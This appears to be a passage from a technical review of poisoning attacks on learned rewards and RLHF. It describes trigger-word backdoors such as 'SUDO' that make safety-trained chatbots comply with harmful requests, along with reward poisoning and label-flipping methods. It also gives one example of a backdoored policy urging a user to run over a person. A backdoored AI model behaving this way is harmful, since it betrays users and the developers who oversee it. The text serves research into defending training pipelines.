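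For its handwritten digit experiments, BadNets added copies of some training images with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and false labels. That corner is always dark in clean images. The experiments covered all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean data, and was sometimes lower. With the pixel on, the attack success rate was at least 99.91%. In a variant that made the network read every digit as the next one up, adding poisoned copies equal to 10% of the training set was enough for the attack to work.

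Gu and colleagues did the same for American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The network labelled over 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. They also put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. But when the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A careful customer might have noticed that drop, but only if they had a network trained on clean data to compare against.

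Almost no clean examples contain the trigger, but the network still has to learn that the trigger overrides everything else in the image. This is probably why the attack needs more than a handful of examples. Some neurons in the traffic-sign network responded only when the sticker was present.

Retraining on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues adapted the American network to Swedish signs by keeping the layers that detect visual features and retraining the rest. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean signs was slightly higher than that of a network adapted from a clean one. When the attacker had amplified the trigger neurons twentyfold, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. InstructGPT's reward model also began as an existing network with a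 new last layer, so a reward model built from a poisoned network could inherit its backdoor in the same way.

### What carries over to learned rewards

The attacks carry over easily to learned values and reward signals, because none of them requires that a correct label exist. In a two-level attack, the attacker can maximise anything they can measure, such as the score a reward model gives to one company's product. RLHF adds a third level, since the attacker must also predict what the policy will learn from the poisoned reward model. A backdoor needs only a trigger and a behaviour the attacker wants.

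Training on comparisons limits which models an attacker can produce. Lu and colleagues showed that in logistic regression, a poisoned example of any kind can offset only a limited amount of the honest data's push away from a given target model, so some targets require a minimum share of poison. Least-squares regression, a common way to fit numeric scores, has no such threshold if the attacker can enter values of any size. A Bradley–Terry reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between paired responses, so the threshold applies to it. By their formula, making such a model prefer the wrong response by a reward gap of 1 in every honest pair would take at least 2.6 poisoned pairs for each honest one. Producing a model that is wrong about only a few pairs would take much less poison.

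The guarantees about error rates apply poorly to reward models. They assume that a system receives the same mix of inputs in use as in training, so a classifier that is wrong about 1% of inputs is wrong 1% of the time. But training a policy against a reward model changes that mix, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose the SFT model gives a certain bad response 1% of the time, poisoning has raised that response's reward to 1 above all the others, and β is 0.1. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it gives that response more than 99% of the time.

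Outlier removal is also likely to be weak on disputed values. A classifier that separates the digits 1 and 7 is easy to defend because honest examples of one digit are far from honest examples of the other. On a disputed comparison, an outlier filter, like RONI, would discard an honest minority's labels along with the attacker's.

Without a correct label, the error rate in the Kearns–Li bound has no clear meaning. A developer can still ask whether the attacker changed the result that honest raters alone would have produced. If the honest raters split 60 to 40, dishonest raters can reverse the majority once they make up just over one sixth of all raters.

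## Altered rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. An attacker who can change the rewards freely can teach the agent almost any policy.

### The smallest change that works

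Large changes are easier to notice, so the attacker looks for the smallest change that works. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

- Minimise the size of the change to the rewards.
- Subject to: in every state, the target action is better than every other action by at least a margin ε.

In a simple example, an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.6. An attacker wants the second action to have the higher reward by 0.1, so the difference between the two rewards has to change by 0.5. If the attacker measures the size of an attack by the sum of squared changes, the smallest attack changes both rewards by 0.25, lowering the first to 0.75 and raising the second to 0.85. The sum of squared changes is then 0.125, half of what it would be if the attacker changed only one reward.

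With more than one state, an action also affects where the agent goes next. The agent then compares actions by their long-run value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the value of continuing from that state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the next state is partly random, the agent averages over the possible next states.

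Suppose that the first action now keeps the agent where it is, and the second moves it for good to a new state that pays 0.8 at every step. With γ = 0.9, leaving is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8. Staying for one step and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 8.02. To make leaving better by 0.1, the attacker has to move this comparison by 0.32. (If one step of delay never pays, a longer delay doesn't either.)

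Raising the reward for leaving by 0.1 increases the advantage of leaving now over waiting a step by only 0.01, because an agent that waits still collects 90% of the bonus. Raising the new state's reward by the same amount increases that advantage by 0.09, because the agent receives this reward at every later step. The smallest successful attack lowers the reward for staying by about 0.18, raises the new state's reward by about 0.16, and raises the reward for leaving by only 0.02. Almost half of the change is to a state where the agent has no choice to make. In a large environment, each reward can affect many decisions in this way, so the attacker has to solve for all the changes together.

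Ma and colleagues showed that a computer can solve this problem exactly for an agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, and that a solution exists for any target policy. They tested the attack on agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The attacker could read the dataset, knew how the agent learned, and changed only the rewards.

In one grid world, the attack moved the agent onto a different route to its goal. The change to the rewards had a size of 2.64 (the square root of the summed squares), compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In another, a change of 0.38 against 11.09 sent the agent to a more distant goal. The third test used a simulated vehicle that learned from 400 records, and a change of 0.73 against 112.94 made it drive to the wrong place. The change was about 0.04 per record, compared with a typical reward of about 5.6. However, the wrong place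 was only one unit from the right one. Ma and colleagues proved bounds on the size of the change needed, and these rise in proportion to how much worse the target policy is than the best one, so a more harmful target would have required a larger change.

### Attacking an agent while it learns

An attacker has to poison a fixed dataset only once, but when an agent learns from live experience, the attacker has to keep altering rewards as they arrive. With the even split from the one-state example, the total change keeps growing, because once the agent prefers the second action, the attacker has to add 0.25 every time the agent takes it. Lowering the first reward by 0.5 instead is twice as large a change by squared size, but the attacker has to make it only when the agent tries the first action, which happens less and less often.

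Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that the average change such an attack makes per step falls towards zero against any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy also shrinks to zero. The attacker needs to know the environment but not the learning algorithm. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presented an attack that doesn't require knowing the environment either. It targets a series of agents and provably comes close to the best fully informed attack.

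Rakhsha and colleagues also let the attacker change where actions lead instead of the rewards they give, which is harder. In their four-state example, reward attacks worked at every margin they tried, while transition attacks became impossible at margins above 0.85. Changing where actions lead makes little difference if all states give about the same reward.

A limit on the size of each change can protect an agent completely. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can move each reward by at most Δ. Over time, such changes can raise or lower an action's long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − γ). Let g be the smallest gap in long-run value between the best and second-best actions in any state. The agent eventually learns the correct policy if

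Δ < (1 − γ) g / 2

Zhang and colleagues also proved that attacks always succeed above a second, higher threshold. They calculated both thresholds for a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent was safe below 0.0069, and an attack was guaranteed to be possible above 0.132. In practice, attacks also worked at 0.1.

One suggestion is to design rewards so that good actions receive much higher rewards than bad ones. That is hard to do for disputed values, where the gap is small even before poisoning.

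An attacker can work much faster by watching the agent's value estimates during training. In the five-state chain, a fixed scheme of altered rewards with a cap of 0.2 needed about 9,430 steps before the target policy held. An adaptive attack with a cap of 1 needed about 30 steps, and an improved version needed 13. The higher cap explains little of this difference, since fixed schemes improved only slightly when Zhang and colleagues raised it. A fixed scheme depends on the agent reaching the states that matter by chance, which takes exponentially longer as the chain grows. The adaptive attack uses rewards to lead the agent there, then changes the agent's estimates just enough to reverse its preference. At a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attack was no faster than a fixed scheme.

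### Agents that generalise

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks that generalise between similar states, because large environments have too many states to estimate each one separately. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks on such agents that require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or of how the environment responds to actions. The attacker saw only the current state, action and reward, and could alter the reward in between 0.5% and 20% of training steps. The individual changes were large compared with the average reward per step, but their total in each episode was also capped.

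Changing rewards at random times had little effect. A better attack picks one action at random in each state and penalises the agent for taking it. In a maze, this will probably penalise the only way forward at some junction. Another attack penalises every action except a randomly chosen one, so the agent learns to wander. The agent soon avoids the penalised actions, which leaves the attacker few rewards to alter. Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on six algorithms, including PPO, in eight standard simulated environments. The attacks lowered the agent's performance in most cases but failed in a few, such as against one algorithm learning to land a spacecraft. Neither attack can teach the agent a policy of the attacker's choice.

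Generalisation can also protect an agent. Suppose an agent assumes that reward is proportional to speed, and its two actions have speeds of 1 and 0.6. When it takes the slower action and receives 0.6, it infers that the faster one would give 1, so it goes back to the faster one. Penalising only the faster action therefore won't keep the agent on the slower one for long. The attacker must also falsify the reward for the slower action for as long as the agent learns.

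*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an exact test for environments where rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. The test is whether some set of linear rewards makes the target policy best while leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged. If so, the attacker's average tampering per episode can shrink towards zero. If not, even standard algorithms without special defences resist any attack whose total tampering grows more slowly than the length of training.

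In linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, the agent ended up with the attacker's policy in 97–100% of the cases where the test predicted that an attack would work. Where it predicted resistance, the attack failed in 88–93% of cases. But the test could classify the same task as vulnerable or robust depending on which features the agent had happened to learn, and the guarantee covers only the linear approximation. The test also covers only one target policy at a time, so an agent that resists one may still be vulnerable to another.

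### Whether cautious algorithms resist

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try an action to find out whether it works. Algorithms for this setting are therefore usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid behaviour the data doesn't cover. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this pessimism makes some agents surprisingly insensitive to false rewards. They trained a simulated hopping robot on rewards that were all zero, random, or the negative of the true ones. It often did better than the policy that collected the data, and stayed upright for longer.

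How people collect data partly explains this. Recordings often stop when a robot falls or a task fails, so the long recordings mostly show success. A pessimistic agent treats whatever follows the end of a recording as bad, so it prefers behaviour that keeps it within the long recordings. This helps only if most of the behaviour in the data is good. Li and colleagues warn that data that covers a wider range of behaviour can make an agent more sensitive to wrong rewards, because it gives the agent more bad behaviour to choose from.

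A deliberate attack can exploit that. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) looked for good and bad policies that the dataset covers well, then changed the rewards so that the good policies looked bad and the bad ones looked good. Pessimism doesn't rule out either kind. The attack worked in most of their tests against leading algorithms, even though the attacker didn't know which algorithm the agent used. It did much more damage than randomly flipping the signs of rewards, the usual test of robustness until then. The robustness that Li and colleagues found therefore applies more to accidental errors than to an attacker who has studied the data.

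Backdoors can get past pessimism too. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, poisoned 5% of the records in datasets for three simulated robots. The poisoned records paired an unusual but possible sensor reading with a harmful action and a high reward. The action stayed close to ones already in the data, so a pessimistic algorithm had little reason to reject it. This attacker had more control than the others in this section, since it could change states and actions as well as rewards. The table shows average scores for agents trained with CQL, a pessimistic algorithm that Zhao and colleagues describe as the strongest defence they tested:

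| Simulated robot | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) did not stop the backdoor, but its agents mostly withstood it when the trigger was rare. Two other cautious algorithms also failed on Walker2d, where a trigger every 10 steps cut their scores from 1,429 to 141 and from 2,035 to 372.

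The attack's strength depended heavily on the choice of records. Zhao and colleagues trained their own model on the dataset and poisoned the records it predicted worst. When they poisoned random records instead, the CQL agent on Walker2d still scored 2,972 with the trigger every 10 steps. Poisoning 10% of the records made the attack stronger in some tests, but it also lowered scores without the trigger to 2,382 on Walker2d and 937 on Hopper, and a developer would probably notice those drops.

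### Who can change the numbers

All of these experiments ran in simulation, and many assumed an attacker who could set rewards freely. In most real training, the developer's own software calculates the reward, and an attacker who could change the reward there could probably tamper with the rest of training too. The assumption is more realistic when the developer gets rewards from outside, such as from a third party's dataset or simulator.

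Among deployed systems, recommendation systems probably come closest to this setting. Zhang and colleagues note that they often use clicks, purchases or viewing time as rewards, and anyone with an account can supply those. An ordinary user can't turn a click into a reward of 50 and controls only their own clicks, but fake accounts can make up for this. Suppose 10% of honest viewers click on item A and 6% click on item B. If fake users make up 5% of each item's viewers, always click on B and never click on A, the measured rates become 9.5% for A and 10.7% for B. The system then learns to prefer B, unless it filters out the fake users or gives them less weight.

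Some conversational systems have used a user's sentiment or the length of the conversation as a reward, which gives users similar access. Chatbots trained with RLHF are less exposed to direct changes, because a reward model produces the reward. An outsider has to influence that model through the comparisons used to train it. This is a version of the target-policy attack that Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. If an automatic check calculates the reward, the outsider has to find a weakness in the check or in the material it relies on.

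## A dishonest annotator who plants a hidden trigger

Rando and Tramèr tested what a dishonest annotator could achieve by poisoning the comparisons that train a chatbot's reward model. Their attacker wants a secret word that makes a safety-trained chatbot comply with any harmful request. Without the word, the chatbot should refuse as usual. They compared the word to "sudo", a Unix command that lets a user override normal permissions, and used "SUDO" as the trigger in most of their experiments.

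### How the attack works

Annotators write harmful requests because the chatbot needs examples of what to refuse. For each request, a model produces two responses and the annotator marks the less harmful one. The dishonest annotator adds the trigger to the end of the request and marks the more harmful response instead. Apart from the trigger, the request looks no worse than other annotators' requests.

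If the attack works, the reward model ranks the same two responses in opposite orders depending on the trigger:

r(prompt, harmless response) > r(prompt, harmful response)

r(prompt + trigger, harmless response) < r(prompt + trigger, harmful response)

Rando and Tramèr simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset. They added the trigger to the prompts in a random subset of these comparisons and swapped the labels in that subset. They then ran the full RLHF process on two versions of the language model LLaMA-2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), starting with SFT on the responses marked as better.

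Two details of this set-up affect the results. PPO reused the prompts from the comparisons, so the trigger appeared in the policy's prompts during reinforcement learning. The SFT data also included the poisoned conversations, so the model had already been trained to imitate harmful responses to triggered prompts before the reward model existed.

### Half a percent is enough for the reward model

The researchers tested each reward model on about 2,200 new comparisons, once as written and once with the trigger added to every prompt. The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the original annotator preferred:

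| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A developer who tested these models on ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong. With the trigger, 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%) cut the 7B model's accuracy from 73% to about 42%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had mostly stopped telling harmful responses from harmless ones and only slightly favored the harmful ones. A complete reversal would score about 27%, because the clean model disagrees with the annotators that often. Getting close to a complete reversal required poisoning about 5% of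 the comparisons.

The reward model already has to recognise harmful responses in order to rank them low, which is probably why so few poisoned examples are enough. They only have to train it to reverse its ranking when the trigger is present.

The attacker doesn't need to choose the conversations or the trigger carefully. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, poisoning the conversations with the largest gap in harmfulness worked slightly worse than choosing at random, and lowered accuracy on triggered prompts to 49%. At 3%, it worked better than random choice and lowered accuracy to 29%. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well as "SUDO".

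### The policy needs about ten times as much

The researchers tested each policy on 224 new prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. The 13B policy was no more resistant than the 7B one. In one example, a user asks whether to run over a person who won't move out of the way of their car. With the trigger, the 7B policy trained on 4% poisoned comparisons still objected, but the one trained on 10% told the user to do it.

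On prompts without the trigger, the average harmlessness score stayed high at every poison rate, but that score doesn't measure whether responses are useful. In the printed examples, both policies trained at the 10% poison rate answered harmful prompts without the trigger with only three dots. Rando and Tramèr's RLHF runs were prone to degenerate outputs in general, so the poison may not be the cause, but a developer who read the responses would probably investigate.

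The policy withstood much higher poisoning rates than the reward model because the attacker no longer labels anything during PPO. The policy has to write a harmful response to a triggered prompt by itself before the reward model can reward it. At 0.5% poison, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and even then the reward model barely favours harmful responses. The other 199 prompts train the policy to refuse, so it learns to refuse everything. At 5%, one prompt in 20 contains the trigger, and the reward for complying is much more reliable.

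Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may tolerate poisoned labels because it already has to tolerate a lot of honest disagreement between annotators. This fits their results poorly, since the annotators' labels are used to train the reward model, which failed with only 0.5% of the data poisoned.

Either of two changes made 3% poison enough to plant a backdoor. One was to run PPO over the prompts twice. This gave a weaker backdoor than a single pass at 5%, even though the policy saw more triggered prompts, so the number of triggered prompts can't be the only factor. The quality of the reward model probably matters more, since the 7B reward model still judged 38% of triggered pairs correctly at 3% poison, but only 28% at 5%. The other change was to poison only the most harmful conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well for murder but had little effect on other harmful topics.

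Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker. That depends on how many annotators there are. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, so two dishonest ones would have supplied 5% of the data if all had done equal work. An attacker in a crowd of thousands would need many accomplices or fake accounts.

Low poison rates also seem to give unreliable backdoors. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) hid triggers in five LLaMA-2 models and asked teams to find them. The researchers poisoned 25% of the data to make sure that every backdoor was strong. One team found one trigger exactly and a second trigger except for its final exclamation mark. But the two best teams relied on comparing the five models' internal representations of words, which a developer with only one suspect model can't do.

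### Why the backdoor reached new topics

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models with SFT alone, on data with 5% and 10% poison. The trigger did not unlock harmful responses to new prompts. After PPO on the same data, the trigger did unlock them, even on topics that the poisoned prompts hadn't covered. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes the backdoor to generalize.

SFT trains the model to reproduce a particular response to a particular prompt, whereas in PPO the policy generates its own responses and a poisoned reward model gives a high score to any harmful response if the trigger is present. The easiest way for the policy to get that reward is to learn to comply with triggered requests in general. Rando and Tramèr hypothesise that PPO tends to generalise, and their comparison supports this but doesn't show how it happens.

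Later work shows that SFT can also spread a backdoor if the attacker has better examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, published by Sanderson and colleagues in June 2026, tests attacks at several stages of training. Their SFT data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In 2% of those refusals (90 examples), they added a trigger and replaced the refusal with a response that complied. The resulting models complied with over 90% of held-out harmful requests from the same dataset when the trigger was present, and with almost none when it wasn't.

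The difference probably comes from how harmful the responses are. An attacker who writes SFT examples can make every one plainly harmful, but Rando and Tramèr's annotator has to pick the worse of two model-written responses, and sometimes neither is harmful. In one pair from the Anthropic data, about ambushing a politician, both responses dodge the question. Imitating responses like these would do little to teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

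### Small poisons at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues studied what happens to a backdoor planted in SFT when the developer then trains on preferences. They used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B and 8B), and took their comparisons from the same Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr used. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." They measured the attack success rate as how often the finished model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

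When the comparisons were clean, preference training seemed to remove the backdoor. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero for every model with both DPO and PPO. A developer who tested only the finished model would conclude that the SFT data had done no damage.

Poisoning the comparisons as well changed the result. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B with DPO, where the first column gives the share of the 4,500 refusals and not of all SFT data:

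| SFT refusals poisoned | DPO comparisons poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two poisons additive because more of either one raises the attack success rate. The term is a little loose, since SFT poison adds nothing when the comparisons are clean. They also count poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons as equal to poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons, but the split attack needs fewer poisoned examples, because 0.5% of the refusals is only about 23. The attack still depends mainly on the DPO stage, where 2% poison succeeds without any SFT poison.

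With PPO, by contrast, poisoning either the SFT data or 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect if the other dataset was clean. The attack succeeded on the larger models with 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons poisoned, but it failed on Qwen3 1.7B even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. For Llama-3, poisoning just 0.5% of the refusals along with 5% of the comparisons made triggered responses clearly more harmful.

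The likely explanation is that PPO learns only from the responses it samples, so it can only reinforce what the policy already does. In theory, the best policy under the RLHF objective would favour a highly rewarded response however rare it was at the start. Suppose PPO makes one pass over 2,100 triggered prompts, about 5% of the comparisons, and the starting policy complies with one harmful request in 10,000. The policy then has about a 19% chance of writing at least one harmful response. If SFT poison has raised its compliance to 90%, it writes about 1,900 harmful responses, and the poisoned reward model can reward them all. A clean reward model would penalise those same responses, which is why clean preference training suppresses the backdoor.

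With DPO, the attacker doesn't have this problem. The harmful responses are already in the comparisons, and the policy trains on them directly.

The two poisons combined this well only when they used the same trigger. One attacker who can reach both datasets is therefore much more dangerous than two who each poison a little data independently. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other and used different triggers. They poisoned 1% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO comparisons for Llama-3, then scored the responses with a clean reward model, which gives more harmful responses lower scores. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Using both triggers gave about the same result as using the DPO trigger alone. With PPO and 3% of the comparisons poisoned, neither trigger had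 much effect.

### What clean training removes

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, but one of their experiments suggests otherwise. They planted a backdoor in SFT, trained with clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned comparisons. This did not restore the backdoor. Some trace may have survived in the network, but clean DPO had removed enough to stop an attack that works when that step is skipped. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, survived into PPO.

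Jailbreak backdoors may be unusually easy to remove, because they make a model do what safety training penalises. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours by poisoning 0.1% of the models' pre-training data. Clean SFT and DPO overwrote the jailbreak backdoor. The other three persisted: producing gibberish on a trigger, repeating a private prompt on a trigger, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. Training on harmlessness preferences does little to penalise those three.

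The same goes for agents, which are models that act on a computer instead of just answering. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that an agent would download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a certain kind of file path. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The success rate for their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after clean reinforcement learning. The DPO stage used Anthropic's safety preferences, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but the requests containing the trigger looked harmless. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of a file path, the final success rate was only 10.5%.

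Sometimes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rather than preference training or reinforcement learning, removes most of a backdoor's effect. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a coding model that already has a backdoor. Clean SFT cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% across three models, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed it by at most one percentage point in the main test. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to survive this training, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time on one model at the end.

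Clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned SFT examples to teach models to send questions to an attacker's server, which sent back correct answers. After SFT, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised the rate to 40–98% on the training prompts and 13–30% on new ones. When the researchers planted the behaviour more weakly, the same training did not amplify it.

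Lai and colleagues conclude from this that, as a general rule, reinforcement learning strengthens a planted behaviour if it earns more reward than the alternatives and suppresses it if it earns less. The rule fits the PPO results well. Complying with harmful requests loses reward under a clean reward model and gains it under a poisoned one, but only if the planted behaviour is common enough to come up during training. A developer therefore can't count on clean training to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the planted behaviour lowers the model's reward.

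### Whether RLHF is robust

Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as surprisingly robust, because an attacker has to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons. But that figure comes from an attack on two stages of training, since SFT also used the poisoned conversations. They say in a footnote that they included the poison in SFT for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they report no results for that case.

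Sanderson and colleagues tested the reward-model attack with clean SFT data, and it failed at 5%. The evidence is slightly inconsistent. The caption of the chart showing this result names Qwen3 1.7B, but the chart also shows the combined attack succeeding, which the text says Qwen3 1.7B resisted. The scores for Llama-3 8B are clearer, with triggered responses becoming more harmful only when both stages were poisoned.

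This doesn't prove the footnote wrong, because the two experiments started PPO from different models. Sanderson and colleagues had trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals, so it would rarely comply with a harmful request. Rando and Tramèr trained their SFT model on ordinary preferred responses from the Anthropic data, some of them about helpfulness. Clean PPO made that model substantially more harmless, so it must have had plenty of room to improve. A model that sometimes complies gives PPO compliant responses to reinforce, even if its SFT data is clean. The triggers and training settings also differed. Rerunning the 2023 experiment with clean SFT data would settle the question, but neither paper reports doing so.

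An annotator who can poison only the comparisons may find RLHF with PPO harder to attack than the 2023 paper suggested, at least when the developer has first trained the model to refuse. The protection comes from a starting policy that hardly ever writes the responses the attacker wants to reward, not from the reward model, which 0.5% poison badly damaged. An attacker who can put a few dozen examples into the SFT data can remove this protection. It also doesn't extend to DPO, where 2% poison was enough without poisoning the SFT data.

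Developers can unintentionally give an annotator access to both stages. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out that the same preference pairs often train both the SFT model and the reward model. A single false label then teaches the SFT model to write the harmful response and the reward model to score it highly. In their attacks, which used no trigger, separating the two datasets made the poison less effective. Separate datasets help less if the same people produce both. InstructGPT's SFT examples were separate from its rankings, but a dishonest contractor could have worked on both.

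## Flipped and injected comparisons in preference datasets

Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator wrote both the prompts and the labels, and so could plant a trigger. Many annotators only choose between two responses that someone else supplies, so they can only reverse labels. Other attackers can't change existing labels but can add their own pairs to a public dataset that developers download.

### Choosing which labels to flip

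An attacker who can flip only a few labels has to choose them well. Wu and colleagues studied this choice for an attacker who wants a reward model to score one outcome above the others (promotion) or below them (demotion). For example, a company might want to demote a competitor's product, or someone might want a chatbot to stop giving out information about vaccines. Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the researchers developed two shortcuts.

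One shortcut estimates each label's influence from gradients. The attacker measures progress by

U = R(target) − average R of the other outcomes

and works out how U would change if a single label shifted slightly. That shift changes the training loss, which moves the reward model's parameters by

−H⁻¹ × (the label's effect on the gradient of the loss)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Roughly, a label moves the parameters a long way in directions that the rest of the data leaves loose, and hardly at all in directions that the rest of the data pins down. Real labels can't shift slightly, so the attacker treats them as adjustable numbers during the calculation and then flips the ones that moved most. Training also starts from random parameters that the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker repeats the calculation from several random starts and averages the results.

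H has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. For large language models, Wu and colleagues therefore used only the other shortcut, which ranks comparisons by their distance from the target. The attacker promotes a response by flipping the comparisons in which the loser most resembles it, or demotes it by flipping those in which the winner does. The simplest version compares the responses' features directly and needs no access to a reward model. An annotator could roughly follow it by hand, voting for anything that looks like the target.

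The table shows the best promotion attack in each setting. The researchers averaged five runs in every setting except the language model. The target was always the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest, so these were hard cases.

| What the reward model judged | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of a language model's answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
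| Amazon product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Movements of a simulated hopping robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Movements of two other simulated robots | 10% | Just over 50% |

The language model result came from a single run on about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is roughly 90 labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the result largely to the dataset, which has a limited set of prompts and many nearly identical responses. Flipping a few labels on near-copies of the target has almost the same effect as flipping them on the target itself. A dataset with more varied responses would probably be harder to attack, and the robot results fit that explanation. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell little in most tests, especially at low poison rates, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

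The attack also survived RLHF. The researchers randomly picked a response that the policy chose less than 1% of the time without an attack. With 1% of the labels flipped, the policy chose it 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99%.

### Longer answers, and somewhat more harmful ones

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped labels to change a chatbot's general habit rather than promote one response. They wanted the chatbot to give longer answers without becoming noticeably less safe. Longer answers cost more because AI companies usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word).

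Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip in three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which the shorter response won.
2. Keep the ones where a clean reward model scores the two responses most nearly equal.
3. Of those, flip the ones with the largest difference in length.

The second step helps keep the attack hidden. If a clean reward model gives two responses similar safety scores, reversing their ranking barely contradicts the rest of the safety data.

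Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on it and then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. For comparison, they also flipped the same number of labels at random among the comparisons that the shorter response had won:

| | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model gave | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
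| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

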